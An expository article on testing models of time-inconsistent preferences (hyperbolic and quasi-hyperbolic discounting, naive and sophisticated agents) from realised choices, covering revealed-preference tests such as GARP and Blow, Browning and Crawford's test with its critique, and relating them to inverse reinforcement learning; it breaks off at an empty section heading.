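# Testing models of time-inconsistent preferences from realised choices, and inferring an AI system's goals from its actions

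## Time-inconsistent preferences and what realised choices leave out

An agent has time-inconsistent preferences when it ranks two courses of action one way in advance and the opposite way when the time comes to act, despite having learned nothing new in between. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) gives the example of an unpleasant job that would take seven hours on 1 April or eight hours on 15 April. In February, almost anyone would choose to do it on 1 April, but when that day came, most people would put it off until 15 April. Economists use models of such preferences to explain procrastination, low savings, and some people's willingness to pay to restrict their own future options.

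Models of time-inconsistent preferences are hard to test because a person who makes plans and drops them leaves a record of the actions but not of the dropped plans. In *Revealed preferences for dynamically inconsistent models* (2023), the economists Federico Echenique and Gerelt Tserenjigmid call the choices that an agent actually made "on path" data. Off-path behaviour, meaning what the agent planned and what it would have chosen in situations it never reached, would be the most useful evidence for anyone who suspects that the agent's preferences shift over time. Without that evidence, could any sequence of realised choices show a model of time-inconsistent preferences to be false?

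A version of this question arises in AI research on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers an agent's reward function (a numerical statement of its goals) from its behaviour. Every IRL method assumes a behavioural model, which describes how rewards produce behaviour. If the agent discounts the future in a way that the model excludes, the inferred goals can be wrong, and it matters whether anyone could ever detect the mistake from the agent's actions.

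### Discounting and Strotz's result

To discount is to give a payoff less weight the later it arrives. Write d(t) for the weight on a payoff t periods away, with d(0) = 1. Three forms of d recur in the literature:

- exponential discounting, d(t) = δᵗ, with δ between 0 and 1;
- hyperbolic discounting, d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), with k above 0;
- quasi-hyperbolic discounting, d(t) = βδᵗ for every t from 1 onwards, with β between 0 and 1.

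An exponential weight shrinks by the same proportion every period. A hyperbolic weight shrinks quickly at first and then ever more slowly, so with k = 1 the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The quasi-hyperbolic form puts all of the extra impatience into the step from now to the next period. Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), borrowed it from an older model of altruism between generations because it resembles the hyperbola and is nearly as easy to work with as the exponential. With Laibson's illustrative values of β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, the weight drops from 1 to 0.594 in the first period, then only to 0.588 and 0.582 in the next two.

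The parameter β measures present bias. In the example of the April job, with δ = 1, both dates are in the future when viewed from February, so a person compares 7β with 8β hours' worth of unpleasantness and prefers the seven hours. On 1 April the person compares 7 with 8β, and anyone with β below 7/8 postpones the job.

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, found that only exponential discount functions never produce such a reversal. Strotz imagined a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and may reconsider at any date. The best plan equalises discounted marginal utility across dates, where marginal utility is the extra satisfaction from one more unit of consumption and discounting multiplies it by the weight on that date. So marginal utility has to rise along the plan at the same proportional rate as the weights fall.

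After τ periods, a date that was t periods away is only t − τ away, so its weight comes from a different part of the discount function. The old plan is still the best one only if the function falls at the same proportional rate on both parts. This has to hold for every date and every τ, so the rate must be constant, which means the function has the form kᵗ. In Strotz's example, if 1957 and 1958 have the same relative importance in 1957 as they had in 1956, a person who divides consumption between them in 1956 will still choose that division in 1957.

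The result holds only if the weight on a date depends on how far off the date is, not on which date it is. Strotz's example is champagne on a birthday, 26 September. A person may value that glass highly because it is close, so that its weight grows as the day approaches. The person may instead value it highly because it is the birthday, and then its weight stays the same all year. Caring more about some calendar dates than others is consistent over time. An observer who does not know how much an agent enjoys each date could therefore confuse the two reasons.

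### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

When an agent's preferences change over time, which plan is best for it depends on when the plan is judged. Strotz distinguished the person who fails to notice the conflict between their present and future preferences (a "spendthrift"), the person who binds their future self, and the person who picks the best plan among those they will actually follow. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives similar definitions for reinforcement learning agents, where a policy is a rule that assigns actions to situations.

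A resolute agent keeps to the plan that was best at the start and goes on valuing everything from the standpoint of that date. A naive agent works out the best plan afresh in each situation and takes its first step, wrongly expecting to carry out the rest. A sophisticated agent takes only actions that are best given what it will actually do afterwards. Economists usually find the sophisticated agent's behaviour by treating the person at each date as a separate player in a game and solving the game backwards from the end. Skalse and Abate prove that the distinction disappears under exponential discounting, where resolute, naive and sophisticated policies are all just optimal policies.

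In their gym example, the agent starts outside and can buy a membership or go home. If it buys, it can exercise or go home. If it exercises, it enjoys the benefit one period later. The rewards are −1 for buying, −16 for exercising, 30 for enjoying the benefit and 0 for going home. The agent discounts hyperbolically, weighting a reward t periods away by 1/(1 + t).

At the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Buying the membership and then going home is worth −1, and going home at once is worth 0, so the full plan is best. Once the agent has bought the membership, though, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is still worth 0.

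The benefit always comes one period after the effort, and exercise is worthwhile if the weight on the benefit is more than 16/30, or about 0.53, of the weight on the effort. At the start, the weights on the benefit and the effort are 1/3 and 1/2, a ratio of 0.67, so exercise is worthwhile. At the gym they are 1/2 and 1, a ratio of 0.5, so the preference reverses. For an exponential discounter, the ratio would be the same both times.

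The resolute agent buys the membership and exercises. The naive agent buys it, intending to exercise, but then goes home instead. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would not exercise, so buying a membership would give it −1 with no benefit, and it goes home without buying one.

Sophistication can limit procrastination, rather than lead a person to give up early on a good plan. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a person who must write a report on one of four Saturdays and so miss that day's film. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, with β = 1/2 and δ = 1. A time-consistent person writes on the first Saturday and misses the worst film. A naive person puts the report off each week because next week's loss counts only half (2.5 against 3, then 4 against 5, then 6.5 against 8), and ends up missing the best film. A sophisticated person knows on the second Saturday that they would put the report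 off on the third, so waiting would mean missing the film worth 13. Even at half weight, that loss is worse than missing the film worth 5, so they write on the second Saturday.

The three kinds of person have the same tastes in film but write the report on different dates. Suppose an observer sees only that someone wrote the report on the second Saturday, and does not know which films that person likes. That person might be a sophisticated procrastinator, or might have no self-control problem and a low opinion of the second film.

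### How economists test for stable preferences

Researchers usually handle unknown tastes with revealed preference analysis, which tests whether any utility function of a permitted kind could have produced the choices. If one could, the data are rationalisable. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, point out that a constant utility function rationalises every possible set of purchases, because a consumer who is indifferent between everything might buy anything. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, Skalse and Abate note that if the reward is 0 everywhere, every policy is resolute, naive and sophisticated at once. A model is therefore testable only if the researcher restricts the permitted utility or reward functions. For ordinary shopping, it is enough to require that the consumer prefers more to less.

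Suppose a shopper has 10 to spend each week on apples and bread. In week one an apple costs 1 and a loaf costs 2, and the shopper buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. In week two an apple costs 2 and a loaf costs 1, and the shopper buys 4 apples and 2 loaves. Each basket costs 10 when bought, but at week one's prices the second would have cost only 8. The shopper could have bought the second basket with money left over, so choosing the first reveals a strict preference for the first. At week two's prices the first basket would have cost 8, so choosing the second reveals a strict preference for the second. No stable utility function that rises with quantity can fit both choices, because it would have to rank each basket above the other.

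The Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) extends this to any number of purchases. One bundle is revealed preferred to another if the consumer bought it when the other cost no more, and strictly revealed preferred if the other cost less. GARP rules out cycles in which a chain of such preferences leads from bundle A to bundle B and B is strictly revealed preferred to A.

Anyone who maximises a stable, increasing utility function satisfies GARP. The surprising half is the converse, which Sydney Afriat proved in 1967: if a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, then some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalises it. The proof goes through a set of inequalities. GARP holds exactly when one can find a number uₜ for each purchase xₜ, made at prices pₜ, and a positive number λₜ, such that

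uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of purchases s and t.

Here uₜ is the utility of purchase t, and λₜ is the value of a little more money at that point. The inequalities are linear, so a computer can check them quickly. Any solution directly gives a utility function, in which the utility of each bundle x is the smallest of the values uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ). Once the data pass GARP, there is nothing left to test about stable preferences in this setting. An equally exact test for time-inconsistent preferences is much harder to find.

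Passing a test may mean very little if the test has low power, which is the chance that it rejects the model when the behaviour does not come from it. *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) gives the extreme case of two budgets that do not cross, where no choices can violate GARP. In the apples and bread example, a shopper who picked a random point on each budget line would violate GARP one time in nine, so the test would miss most random shoppers. Adding budgets increases the test's power. In an experiment on generosity that the paper re-examines, random choosers would have violated GARP about 75% of the time, but only 9% of the real subjects did.

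However, the test's power depends on the alternative it is measured against, and random choice is only one. For one pair of budgets, uniformly random choices violate GARP about 12% of the time. If researchers instead shuffle the real choices among subjects, the violation rate can be 25% or zero, depending on where those choices lie on the budgets.

### What one path through the gym can refute

In the gym example, suppose an observer who knows the rewards but not how the agent discounts sees the agent go home at once. A sophisticated hyperbolic discounter would do this, but so would an exponential discounter with γ = 0.5 (computer scientists usually write γ for the economists' δ), for whom the full plan is worth −1 − 8 + 7.5 = −1.5. The observer therefore can't tell from the realised choice whether the agent has a self-control problem that it understands or is merely impatient.

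Off the path, the two agents are quite different. At the start, the sophisticated agent values the full plan at 1 and would give up any amount less than 1 for a contract forcing it to exercise. The impatient agent would not take the contract even for free. O'Donoghue and Rabin mention that researchers look for demand for such commitment devices because no time-consistent preferences can explain it. If nobody offers the agent a contract, the record will not show whether it would have accepted one.

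"Buy, then go home" is more informative. Going home has a reward of 0 whenever it happens, so from the start this path is worth −1 under every discount function, which is worse than going home at once. An exponential discounter therefore never takes it, and neither does a resolute or sophisticated agent, whatever its discount function. With these rewards, only a naive agent could take this path.

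That refutation assumes that buying is worth −1. Suppose the observer does not know this value and allows that the agent may like owning a membership card. If buying is worth +1, an exponential discounter with γ = 0.5 values buying and going home at 1, the full plan at 0.5 and going home without buying at 0. It therefore buys and goes home, even though its preferences are time-consistent.

| Path | Agent with weights 1/(1 + t) that takes it | Exponential discounter, all rewards known | Exponential discounter, reward for buying unknown |
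|---|---|---|---|
| Buy, exercise, enjoy | Resolute | Possible if γ is above about 0.59 | Possible |
| Buy, go home | Naive | Impossible | Possible, e.g. with buying worth +1 and γ = 0.5 |
| Go home at once | Sophisticated | Possible if γ is below about 0.59 | Possible |

The power of the test depends on what the observer holds fixed. An agent that tosses a fair coin at each choice will buy and then go home a quarter of the time, so when all rewards are known, the test of exponential discounting has a power of one quarter against that agent. If the reward for buying is left free, no path can reject the model and the power falls to zero.

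Even when the rewards are known, the argument also assumes that the agent learned nothing between buying and leaving. A person who joins a gym and goes straight home may have found it full. Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, conclude that studies in which people revise an earlier choice need stronger assumptions than researchers had perhaps appreciated. But they also find that researchers can identify time inconsistency when preferences over the alternatives can be "priced out", which roughly means measured against something like money.

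Rejecting a model means showing that no admissible parameter values could produce the data. Identifying its parameters is a separate problem, because even plentiful data may not determine which values did. Suppose the observer sees "buy, then go home", knows all the rewards, and fits a naive quasi-hyperbolic agent with δ = 1. The agent buys if −1 + 14β is above 0, and goes home without exercising if −16 + 30β is below 0. Every β between about 0.07 and 0.53 meets both conditions, so the choices are consistent with the model but leave open whether present bias is extreme or moderate. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2025), in *Revisiting the Non-Parametric Analysis of Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, separate the two questions for the same reason, and show that a published test of quasi-hyperbolic spending can admit wrong discount factors even when the data determine the right ones. In inverse reinforcement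 learning (IRL), the ambiguity usually concerns the rewards, since many reward functions can lead to the same policy.

Sometimes different models fit the same choices equally well. *Equivalent Representations of Non-Exponential Discounting Models*, a study of consumption and saving, pairs models of non-exponential discounting with time-consistent models that assume different preferences but predict the same observable behaviour. This matters for policy because the study uses the time-consistent model to judge whether Social Security makes people better off, and choosing the other model could lead to a different judgement.

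Economists who study spending are in a worse position than the observer at the gym because they have no list of rewards. They do see prices, and they usually assume that a household has the same utility function for consumption at every date, so they can't explain a purchase that doesn't fit the model by supposing that the household's tastes were different that month. Any power to reject a model of discounting from one household's spending comes from the prices and this assumption.

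## A test that uses one path of spending

Blow, Browning and Crawford (2021), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, built a test of quasi-hyperbolic discounting that needs only one household's spending record. The test uses what the household bought in each period, the prices of the goods and the interest rate. They showed that the model implies a set of inequalities much like Afriat's for these data, and checked them on a survey of Spanish households.

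The test uses discounted prices. If the interest rate is 10%, a good that will cost 110 next year has a discounted price of 100, because 100 saved now will pay for it. This lets a researcher treat many years of spending as one shopping trip with one budget. Discounted prices fall over time whenever the interest rate is above inflation.

### The game between temporal selves

Blow and colleagues begin with the sophisticated agent and its game between players, or "selves", at different dates. Each self inherits the wealth that the previous one left, decides how much to spend, and passes on the rest. The payoff of the self in charge at date t is

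u(cₜ) + β[δu(cₜ₊₁) + δ²u(cₜ₊₂) + …],

where cₜ is consumption at date t. No self can bind the next one.

Suppose self t considers saving one more unit of money. An exponential discounter only has to compare the marginal utility of spending it now with the discounted marginal utility of spending it next period. A sophisticated self also has to consider what the next self will do with the money. The next self will spend a fraction μ of it, the marginal propensity to consume, and save the remaining 1 − μ.

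The next self is at its own optimum, so it is indifferent between spending its last unit and saving it. But it reaches that indifference after giving everything beyond t + 1 the extra discount β. Self t applies no extra discount between t + 1 and t + 2, since both are in its future. It therefore thinks that each unit the next self saves is worth 1/β times as much as a unit the next self spends. Seen from date t, the extra unit of saving is worth βδ[μ + (1 − μ)/β] times the marginal utility of money next period, and this simplifies to δ[1 − (1 − β)μ]. At the optimum, the last unit spent today must be worth just as much. The result is the Euler equation, the condition that links spending in neighbouring periods:

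u′(cₜ)/pₜ = δ[1 − (1 − β)μₜ₊₁] × u′(cₜ₊₁)/pₜ₊₁.

Here pₜ is the discounted price and u′(cₜ)/pₜ is the extra utility from one more unit of money spent at date t. If β = 1, the square bracket equals 1 and the equation describes an exponential discounter. Otherwise the bracket is a weighted average of β and 1. Laibson (1996) had already pointed this out for a single good in *Hyperbolic Discount Functions, Undersaving, and Savings Policy*.

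So the household's effective discount factor depends on how much of an extra unit of money the next self would spend. With β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, the factor is 0.79 if the next self would spend half of the extra unit and 0.95 if it would spend a tenth. An exponential discounter's factor never changes. If the propensity to consume varies enough between periods, this difference could show up in the household's spending, even without a record of its plans.

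### From the Euler equation to a linear program

Let λₜ stand for u′(cₜ)/pₜ. It plays the same part as the λₜ in Afriat's inequalities. Applying the Euler equation repeatedly from the first date gives

λₜ = λΨₜ/δᵗ, where Ψₜ = 1/[1 − (1 − β)μ₁] × … × 1/[1 − (1 − β)μₜ].

Every factor in Ψₜ is greater than 1, because β is below 1 and μ is above 0. The multipliers Ψ therefore rise over time. Since utility is concave, its graph lies on or below each of its tangents, so for every pair of dates s and t

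uₛ ≤ uₜ + λ(Ψₜ/δᵗ) pₜ·(cₛ − cₜ).

These inequalities are hard for a computer to solve as they stand because they multiply unknowns together. Blow and colleagues avoid this problem by noting that if δ is at most 1, dividing a rising sequence by δᵗ gives another rising sequence. They can therefore set δ and λ to 1 without loss of generality and look for any numbers uₜ and any rising Ψₜ that satisfy the inequalities. This is a linear program, as easy to check as Afriat's. Given a solution, the researcher can work backwards to values of δ, β and the propensities μ that would produce those multipliers. But the procedure doesn't ensure that the fitted utility function would lead to those propensities, which is the flaw that Echenique and Tserenjigmid found.

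Revealed preference tests for the three models differ only in their restrictions on λₜ. GARP requires only that λₜ be positive. Under exponential discounting, it must grow by the same factor, 1/δ, every period. Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, it must rise, but the rate can vary from period to period.

The exponential test is the oldest use of this approach to spending over time. Browning (1989), in *A Nonparametric Test of the Life-Cycle Rational Expectations Hypothesis*, required the marginal utility of discounted expenditure to be the same in every period, which amounts to setting δ = 1. Browning found that postwar aggregate data for the United Kingdom, the United States and Canada all violated this condition, although long stretches of the data satisfied it. Checking marginal conditions is enough in the exponential case because the consumer maximises one concave function over one budget,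 so any spending path that meets the conditions is optimal. Echenique and Tserenjigmid state this as an exact equivalence, and add that any utility function and δ recovered by the exponential test would generate the data.

### Three short spending records

With a single good, the test is easy to do by hand. Marginal utility at date t equals λₜpₜ and must be lower when consumption is higher, so the researcher looks for multipliers λₜ that put λₜpₜ in the opposite order to consumption. With one good, the data always satisfy GARP, because GARP does not restrict the multipliers and they can produce any order.

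| Discounted prices | Consumption | GARP | Exponential, δ at most 1 | Quasi-hyperbolic, δ at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1, 2 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 8, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 4 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| 10, 9, 4, 8 | 1, 4, 3, 2 | Passes | Fails | Fails |

The price doubles from 1 to 2, yet the household buys twice as much in the second period. Marginal utility must therefore be lower in that period, so 2λ₂ must be less than λ₁, which means the multiplier falls by more than half. Both models of discounting rule out any fall in the multiplier, so two periods are enough to reject quasi-hyperbolic discounting, even for a household that satisfies GARP.

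The record with prices (8, 2, 1) comes from Echenique and Tserenjigmid. The household buys less when the price falls by three quarters, then more when the price halves. An exponential discounter's marginal utilities in the three periods would be proportional to 8, 2/δ and 1/δ². Consumption fell in the second period, so 2/δ must be greater than 8, which puts δ below 1/4. Consumption rose in the third, so 1/δ² must be less than 2/δ, which puts δ above 1/2. No single δ satisfies both conditions, so the household would have to be very impatient at first and then much less so.

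Echenique, Imai and Saito, in *Testable Implications of Models of Intertemporal Choice*, found a condition that rules out such records without searching for δ. The test compares periods one and three with period two counted twice. The average delay is the same on both sides, so δ cancels out. The household consumed more in periods one and three than in period two, so the product of their marginal utilities should be smaller than the square of the one in period two. Under exponential discounting, the same should hold for prices, but the product is 8 × 1 = 8 and the square is only 2 × 2 = 4. Their axiom forbids every mismatch of this kind, and they prove that exponential discounting can explain any data without one. A single path of spending can therefore be enough to reject exponential discounting. Their corresponding axiom for quasi-hyperbolic discounting requires data on spending that people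 committed to at the outset, which a survey of realised spending doesn't contain.

The record passes the test of Blow and colleagues. Multipliers proportional to (1, 5, 7) rise over time and give marginal utilities of 8, 10 and 7 for consumption of 3, 2 and 4, so marginal utility falls as consumption rises, as required. These multipliers arise, for example, if δ = 1, β = 0.1 and the household would spend 89% of an extra unit of wealth in the second period and 32% in the third.

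Any explanation requires strong present bias. The multiplier must more than quadruple between the first and second periods, but under the Euler equation it can grow by a factor of at most 1/(βδ). So βδ, the weight on next period's utility, must be below 1/4, whereas Laibson uses 0.59. The household must also live beyond the third period. If the third period were its last, it would spend everything it had left, so μ would equal 1 and the multiplier would grow by a larger factor at that step than at any earlier one. But the multiplier must less than double between the second and third periods, after more than quadrupling between the first and second. Blow and colleagues avoid this constraint because they assume that a survey follows a household for only part of its life.

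A path can also fail the test even if consumption never rises between two dates unless the price is lower at the later one. In one such path, with prices (10, 9, 4, 8), the price falls from 9 to 4 between the second and third periods but the household buys less, so the multiplier must grow by a factor of more than 9/4. Between the first and fourth periods, the price falls from 10 to 8 and the household buys more, so the multiplier must grow by a factor of less than 5/4. Both can't hold, because the multiplier always rises and so can't grow more between the second and third periods than between the first and fourth.

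With a single good, passing the test can be uninformative. Suppose utility is almost linear, so that marginal utility barely changes with consumption. Then λₜ is roughly proportional to 1/pₜ and rises whenever the discounted price falls. If the interest rate stays above inflation throughout, as with prices (8, 2, 1), every possible spending path passes and the test has zero power. At prices (1, 2) the test has some power, because a household that picked a random point on its budget line would fail one time in three.

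The test is more demanding when the records cover many goods, because the household's choices within and between periods must also satisfy GARP. The shopper who bought mostly bread when bread was expensive and mostly apples when apples were expensive would fail whatever the values of the multipliers. Blow and colleagues therefore suggest running the program twice, first with the multipliers left free, which tests for stable tastes over goods, and then with the multipliers required to rise. A household that passes the first run and fails the second has stable tastes but spreads its spending over time in a way the model excludes.

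### The assumptions that give the test its content

The requirement that multipliers rise depends on δ being at most 1. If δ could be any positive number, multiplying any sequence λₜ by δᵗ would make it rise for a large enough δ, so every household that satisfied GARP would pass. For example, the household that bought twice as much at double the price would fit the model with δ = 4 and multipliers λ₁ = 3 and λ₂ = 1, because Ψ would then grow by a factor of 4/3.

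Blow and colleagues justify the cap by citing a review of discounting studies in which every estimate of δ was at most 1. The cap seems reasonable, but it changes what a rejection means. A household that satisfies GARP but fails the second run has been too patient for the model, behaving as if later utility mattered more to it than earlier utility. A pass is not evidence of present bias either, because the multipliers of an exponential discounter with δ below 1 also rise. Only a record that passes this test and fails the exponential one favours the quasi-hyperbolic model over the exponential.

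Blow and colleagues also assume that the household has perfect foresight of its income, prices and interest rates. Under uncertainty, an exponential discounter keeps the marginal utility of money constant only on average (leaving δ aside), because news each period multiplies it by a random factor whose expected value is 1. A time-consistent household could therefore produce the record with multipliers (1, 5, 7). Suppose it faced a one in nine chance of news that would multiply its marginal utility of money by 5, such as the loss of most of its expected income, and otherwise news that would halve it. The expected factor is 5/9 + 4/9 = 1. If the bad news came, and milder bad news then multiplied the figure by 1.4, the household would spend exactly as in the record.

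The researcher sees one path of spending, and so only one draw from each distribution of news. Blow and colleagues acknowledge that suitable unseen shocks to income or wealth can reconcile any sequence of multipliers with exponential discounting. Uncertainty can also hide present bias, which raises current spending, because people who fear bad news save as a precaution and so spend less now.

An unseen borrowing limit causes a similar problem. Suppose the household with prices (1, 2) expected a large payment in the second period and no bank would lend against it. It would consume little at first and more later, even at a higher price. It would behave as if it faced a higher interest rate than the one in the researcher's data. If the recorded rate is zero and the effective rate is 150%, the discounted price in the second period is 2/2.5 = 0.8 instead of 2. This is below the first-period price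 of 1, so buying more in the second period is no longer surprising. The test therefore requires a single asset that the household can use to borrow or lend at one known rate. If the rate were unknown, a researcher could always choose a series of rates that makes the multipliers constant.

Finally, utility has to be separable over time, so that last month's consumption doesn't affect how much the household enjoys this month's. Habits violate this assumption, so a smoker whose craving depends on last month's cigarettes might fail the test without having inconsistent time preferences.

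### Why naive and sophisticated agents pass on the same data

The derivation assumed a sophisticated household, but Blow and colleagues prove that, under their test, a naive quasi-hyperbolic model rationalises exactly the same records.

A naive self at date t plans to spend so that the marginal utility of money next period will be λₜ/(βδ). When that period comes, the next self applies the discount β again and spends more than planned, so the actual λₜ₊₁ is lower than λₜ/(βδ). But it can't be as low as λₜ/δ. If it were, the next self would be planning to consume at least as much in every later period as self t had planned, on top of its own extra spending, and the household wouldn't have enough money. So λₜ₊₁ lies between λₜ/δ and λₜ/(βδ). For a sophisticated household the Euler equation gives the same range, and where λₜ₊₁ falls in that range depends on μ. In both cases the multipliers must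 rise over time, which is the only condition the test checks.

The two types can still spend differently. Blow and colleagues simulate both over ten periods, with the same tastes, δ = 1 and constant discounted prices. They use power utility, in which marginal utility is consumption raised to a negative power, and the size of that power is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. When the coefficient is 0.7, the sophisticated consumer spends more in the early periods than the naive one. When it is 1.5, the two paths are very similar, and the naive consumer spends slightly more at first. An observer who doesn't know the consumer's utility function can't use these differences to tell the types apart.

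Blow and colleagues note that studies that distinguish naive from sophisticated agents generally rely on an up-front cost, such as the price of the gym membership that revealed the agent's naivety. A record of spending on food, fuel and bus fares includes no such cost.

For some utility functions, even full knowledge of the consumer's tastes wouldn't help. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, study cases in which naive and sophisticated consumers spend identically at all prices and budgets, and so would a consumer with some set of stable preferences. The best-known case is logarithmic utility. With β = 0.6, δ = 0.99 and three periods to live, both kinds of present-biased consumer spend like someone who permanently attaches weights of 1, 0.74 and 0.44 to the three dates. These weights aren't exponential, since the second step down is steeper than the first,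 so a test could in principle reject exponential discounting. But someone who allowed any fixed set of weights on calendar dates would find no evidence of changing preferences, however many budgets they observed.

### When present bias looks like ordinary impatience

Over a long horizon, the remaining difference from exponential discounting can also disappear. Laibson (1998) considers a sophisticated consumer with power utility and a fixed interest rate. The fraction of wealth this consumer spends each year approaches a constant as the horizon lengthens, so the effective discount factor δ[1 − (1 − β)μ] does too. An economist who assumed exponential discounting would fit the consumption path perfectly and not notice the mistake.

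In Laibson's main example, β is 0.6, δ is 0.99, relative risk aversion is 3 and the interest rate is 4%. The economist would estimate an annual discount factor of 0.977, although the consumer gives next year's utility a weight of only 0.59 relative to this year's. The estimate is much higher because the consumer spends only about 3.4% of any extra wealth each year. If today's self saves an extra unit, next year's self will keep nearly all of it for later years, and today's self is patient about trade-offs between future years.

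Barro, in *Ramsey Meets Laibson in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, reached a similar result for a whole economy, in which the return on saving may change over time. With logarithmic utility, a change in future interest rates has two opposite effects on current consumption that cancel exactly. Households that cannot commit to future choices therefore consume a constant fraction of their wealth, as they would under exponential discounting. Their effective rate of time preference is roughly the long-run rate divided by β. If the long-run rate is 2% a year and β is between one half and two thirds, the effective rate is 3–4%. Since nobody can observe the long-run rate directly, the economy is indistinguishable from one of exponential discounters with this higher rate.

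These results are consistent with the test, even though the test can accept a path that no exponential discounter would choose, because the two treat the propensity to consume differently. Laibson and Barro fix the form of the utility function, which makes the propensity constant, whereas Blow and colleagues allow any concave utility function and let the propensity take whatever values fit the data.

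Power utility would remove much of that freedom. The household that consumed (3, 2, 4) at prices (8, 2, 1) spent 4 in the second period and 4 in the third, when it had less wealth left. Under power utility, a sophisticated household spends in proportion to its wealth, so its propensity to consume must have risen. But a multiplier that first more than quadruples and then less than doubles requires the propensity to fall, so a sophisticated household with power utility can't have produced this record. Blow and colleagues derive a general restriction of this kind. They conclude that requiring power utility could even allow a weak distinction between the two types of agent, because some data that rule out a sophisticated consumer could still come from a naive one.

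Laibson and Barro each suggest evidence that would distinguish present-biased consumers from exponential discounters. Laibson compares consumers who face persistently different interest rates, for example because their countries tax savings differently. With exponential discounting and power utility, the response of consumption growth to the interest rate is the inverse of relative risk aversion, so it would be one third in the example above. When risk aversion is above 1, a present-biased consumer responds less, because a higher interest rate raises the fraction of wealth they spend and so makes them act less patiently. To use this difference, an economist would need a separate measure of risk aversion. Barro expects to learn more from comparing societies that give people different ways to commit to future consumption.

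Morris and Postlewaite (2020), in *Observational Implications of Non-Exponential Discounting*, construct an example with concave utility in which a sophisticated consumer's saving jumps at a certain level of wealth instead of changing smoothly, which could not happen under exponential discounting. One path of spending would not reveal the jump, because it shows only how much the consumer saved at the wealth they actually had on each date. Detecting the jump would require knowing how much they would have saved with slightly more or slightly less wealth.

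## Paths that pass the test although the model cannot produce them

Echenique and Tserenjigmid proved in 2025 that a household can pass Blow and colleagues' 2021 test with a spending path that no sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic household would choose. The test checks whether the data satisfy the model's first-order, or marginal, conditions for an optimum, but not whether the choices are optimal.

Under exponential discounting, the two checks always agree. Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a path can meet the marginal conditions even though the model cannot produce it. Given the usual smoothness assumptions, every path that the model can produce meets these conditions, so a household that fails the test is still evidence against the model, but one that passes may not be evidence for it.

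### How the utility function fixes the propensity to consume

Echenique and Tserenjigmid work with one good and three periods, the fewest for which quasi-hyperbolic discounting differs from exponential discounting. Self 1 chooses c₁, self 2 chooses c₂ from the remaining money, and self 3 spends what is left on c₃.

Self 2 gives the last period a weight of βδ, so it divides the money until one more unit would be worth the same in either period:

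u′(c₂)/p₂ = βδ × u′(c₃)/p₃.

Self 1's condition is the Euler equation of the original test. If self 2 would spend a fraction μ of any extra money in the second period and leave the rest for the third, self 1 saves until

u′(c₁)/p₁ = [βδμ + δ(1 − μ)] × u′(c₂)/p₂.

The square bracket is the effective discount factor, written as an average of βδ and δ.

In the original test, a researcher may pick any μ between 0 and 1 that makes this equation hold. But self 2's condition already determines μ. When self 2 receives a little more money, c₂ and c₃ both rise, and the condition goes on holding only if the two marginal utilities fall by the same percentage. How fast marginal utility falls, in percentage terms, depends on the curvature of the utility function. Economists measure this by A(c) = −u″(c)/u′(c) and call it absolute risk aversion, because it also measures how much a person dislikes a small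 gamble. For every extra unit of c₂, c₃ rises by A(c₂)/A(c₃) units, so

μ = p₂ / [p₂ + p₃A(c₂)/A(c₃)].

The test leaves out this link. When a household consumes the same amount in the second and third periods, A(c₂) and A(c₃) are equal, so μ is p₂/(p₂ + p₃) for every utility function. Blow and colleagues thought that little was lost by leaving out the link, because assuming concave utility "does not meaningfully restrict" the propensity to consume, but that is wrong in this case.

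### Equal consumption at prices (4, 3, 1)

The two economists first criticised the test in a working paper, *Revealed preferences for dynamically inconsistent models*. It includes the example of a household that consumes one unit in each period at discounted prices of 4, 3 and 1. Because consumption is constant, marginal utility is the same in every period and drops out of both conditions. Self 2's condition becomes βδ = 1/3. Self 1's condition requires an effective discount factor of 3/4, because the price falls from 4 to 3.

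The record passes the first-order test. With δ = 1 and β = 1/3, the effective factor is 1 − 2μ/3, which equals 3/4 if μ is 3/8.

But μ cannot be 3/8. Because consumption is equal in the two periods, self 2 would use extra money to buy equal amounts for each, spending three quarters of it in period 2. So μ is 3/4, and the effective factor is (1/3)(3/4) + δ/4, or (1 + δ)/4. This equals 3/4 only if δ = 2. The model caps δ at 1, so no sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic household could have produced the record.

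Such a household would consume more at the start, because self 2 would spend most of whatever self 1 saved. With logarithmic utility, β = 1/3, δ = 1 and the same budget of 8, it would consume 1.2, 0.8 and 0.8.

A naive household could have produced the record, though neither paper makes the comparison. Suppose marginal utility is 2.25, 1 and 0.75 at consumption levels of 0.5, 1 and 2.5, respectively. With β = 1/3 and δ = 1, the naive self 1 consumes one unit and plans to consume 0.5 in the second period and 2.5 in the third. This plan is optimal because one more unit of money is worth 0.25 to self 1 whichever period it is spent in. In the second period, self 2 drops the plan and consumes one unit in each remaining period.

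Blow and colleagues proved that naive and sophisticated households can pass their test with exactly the same records. This example shows that the equivalence depends on leaving μ free. An exponential household could not have produced the record either, because δ would have to be 3/4 between the first two periods and 1/3 between the last two. A resolute household would need a β of 9/4, so it is ruled out too. An observer who accepted the cap on δ and the other assumptions, and who knew that the third period was the last, could therefore infer from this path alone that the household was naive, even though its plan to consume 0.5 and then 2.5 never appears in the data.

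### The risk aversion that a passing record may require

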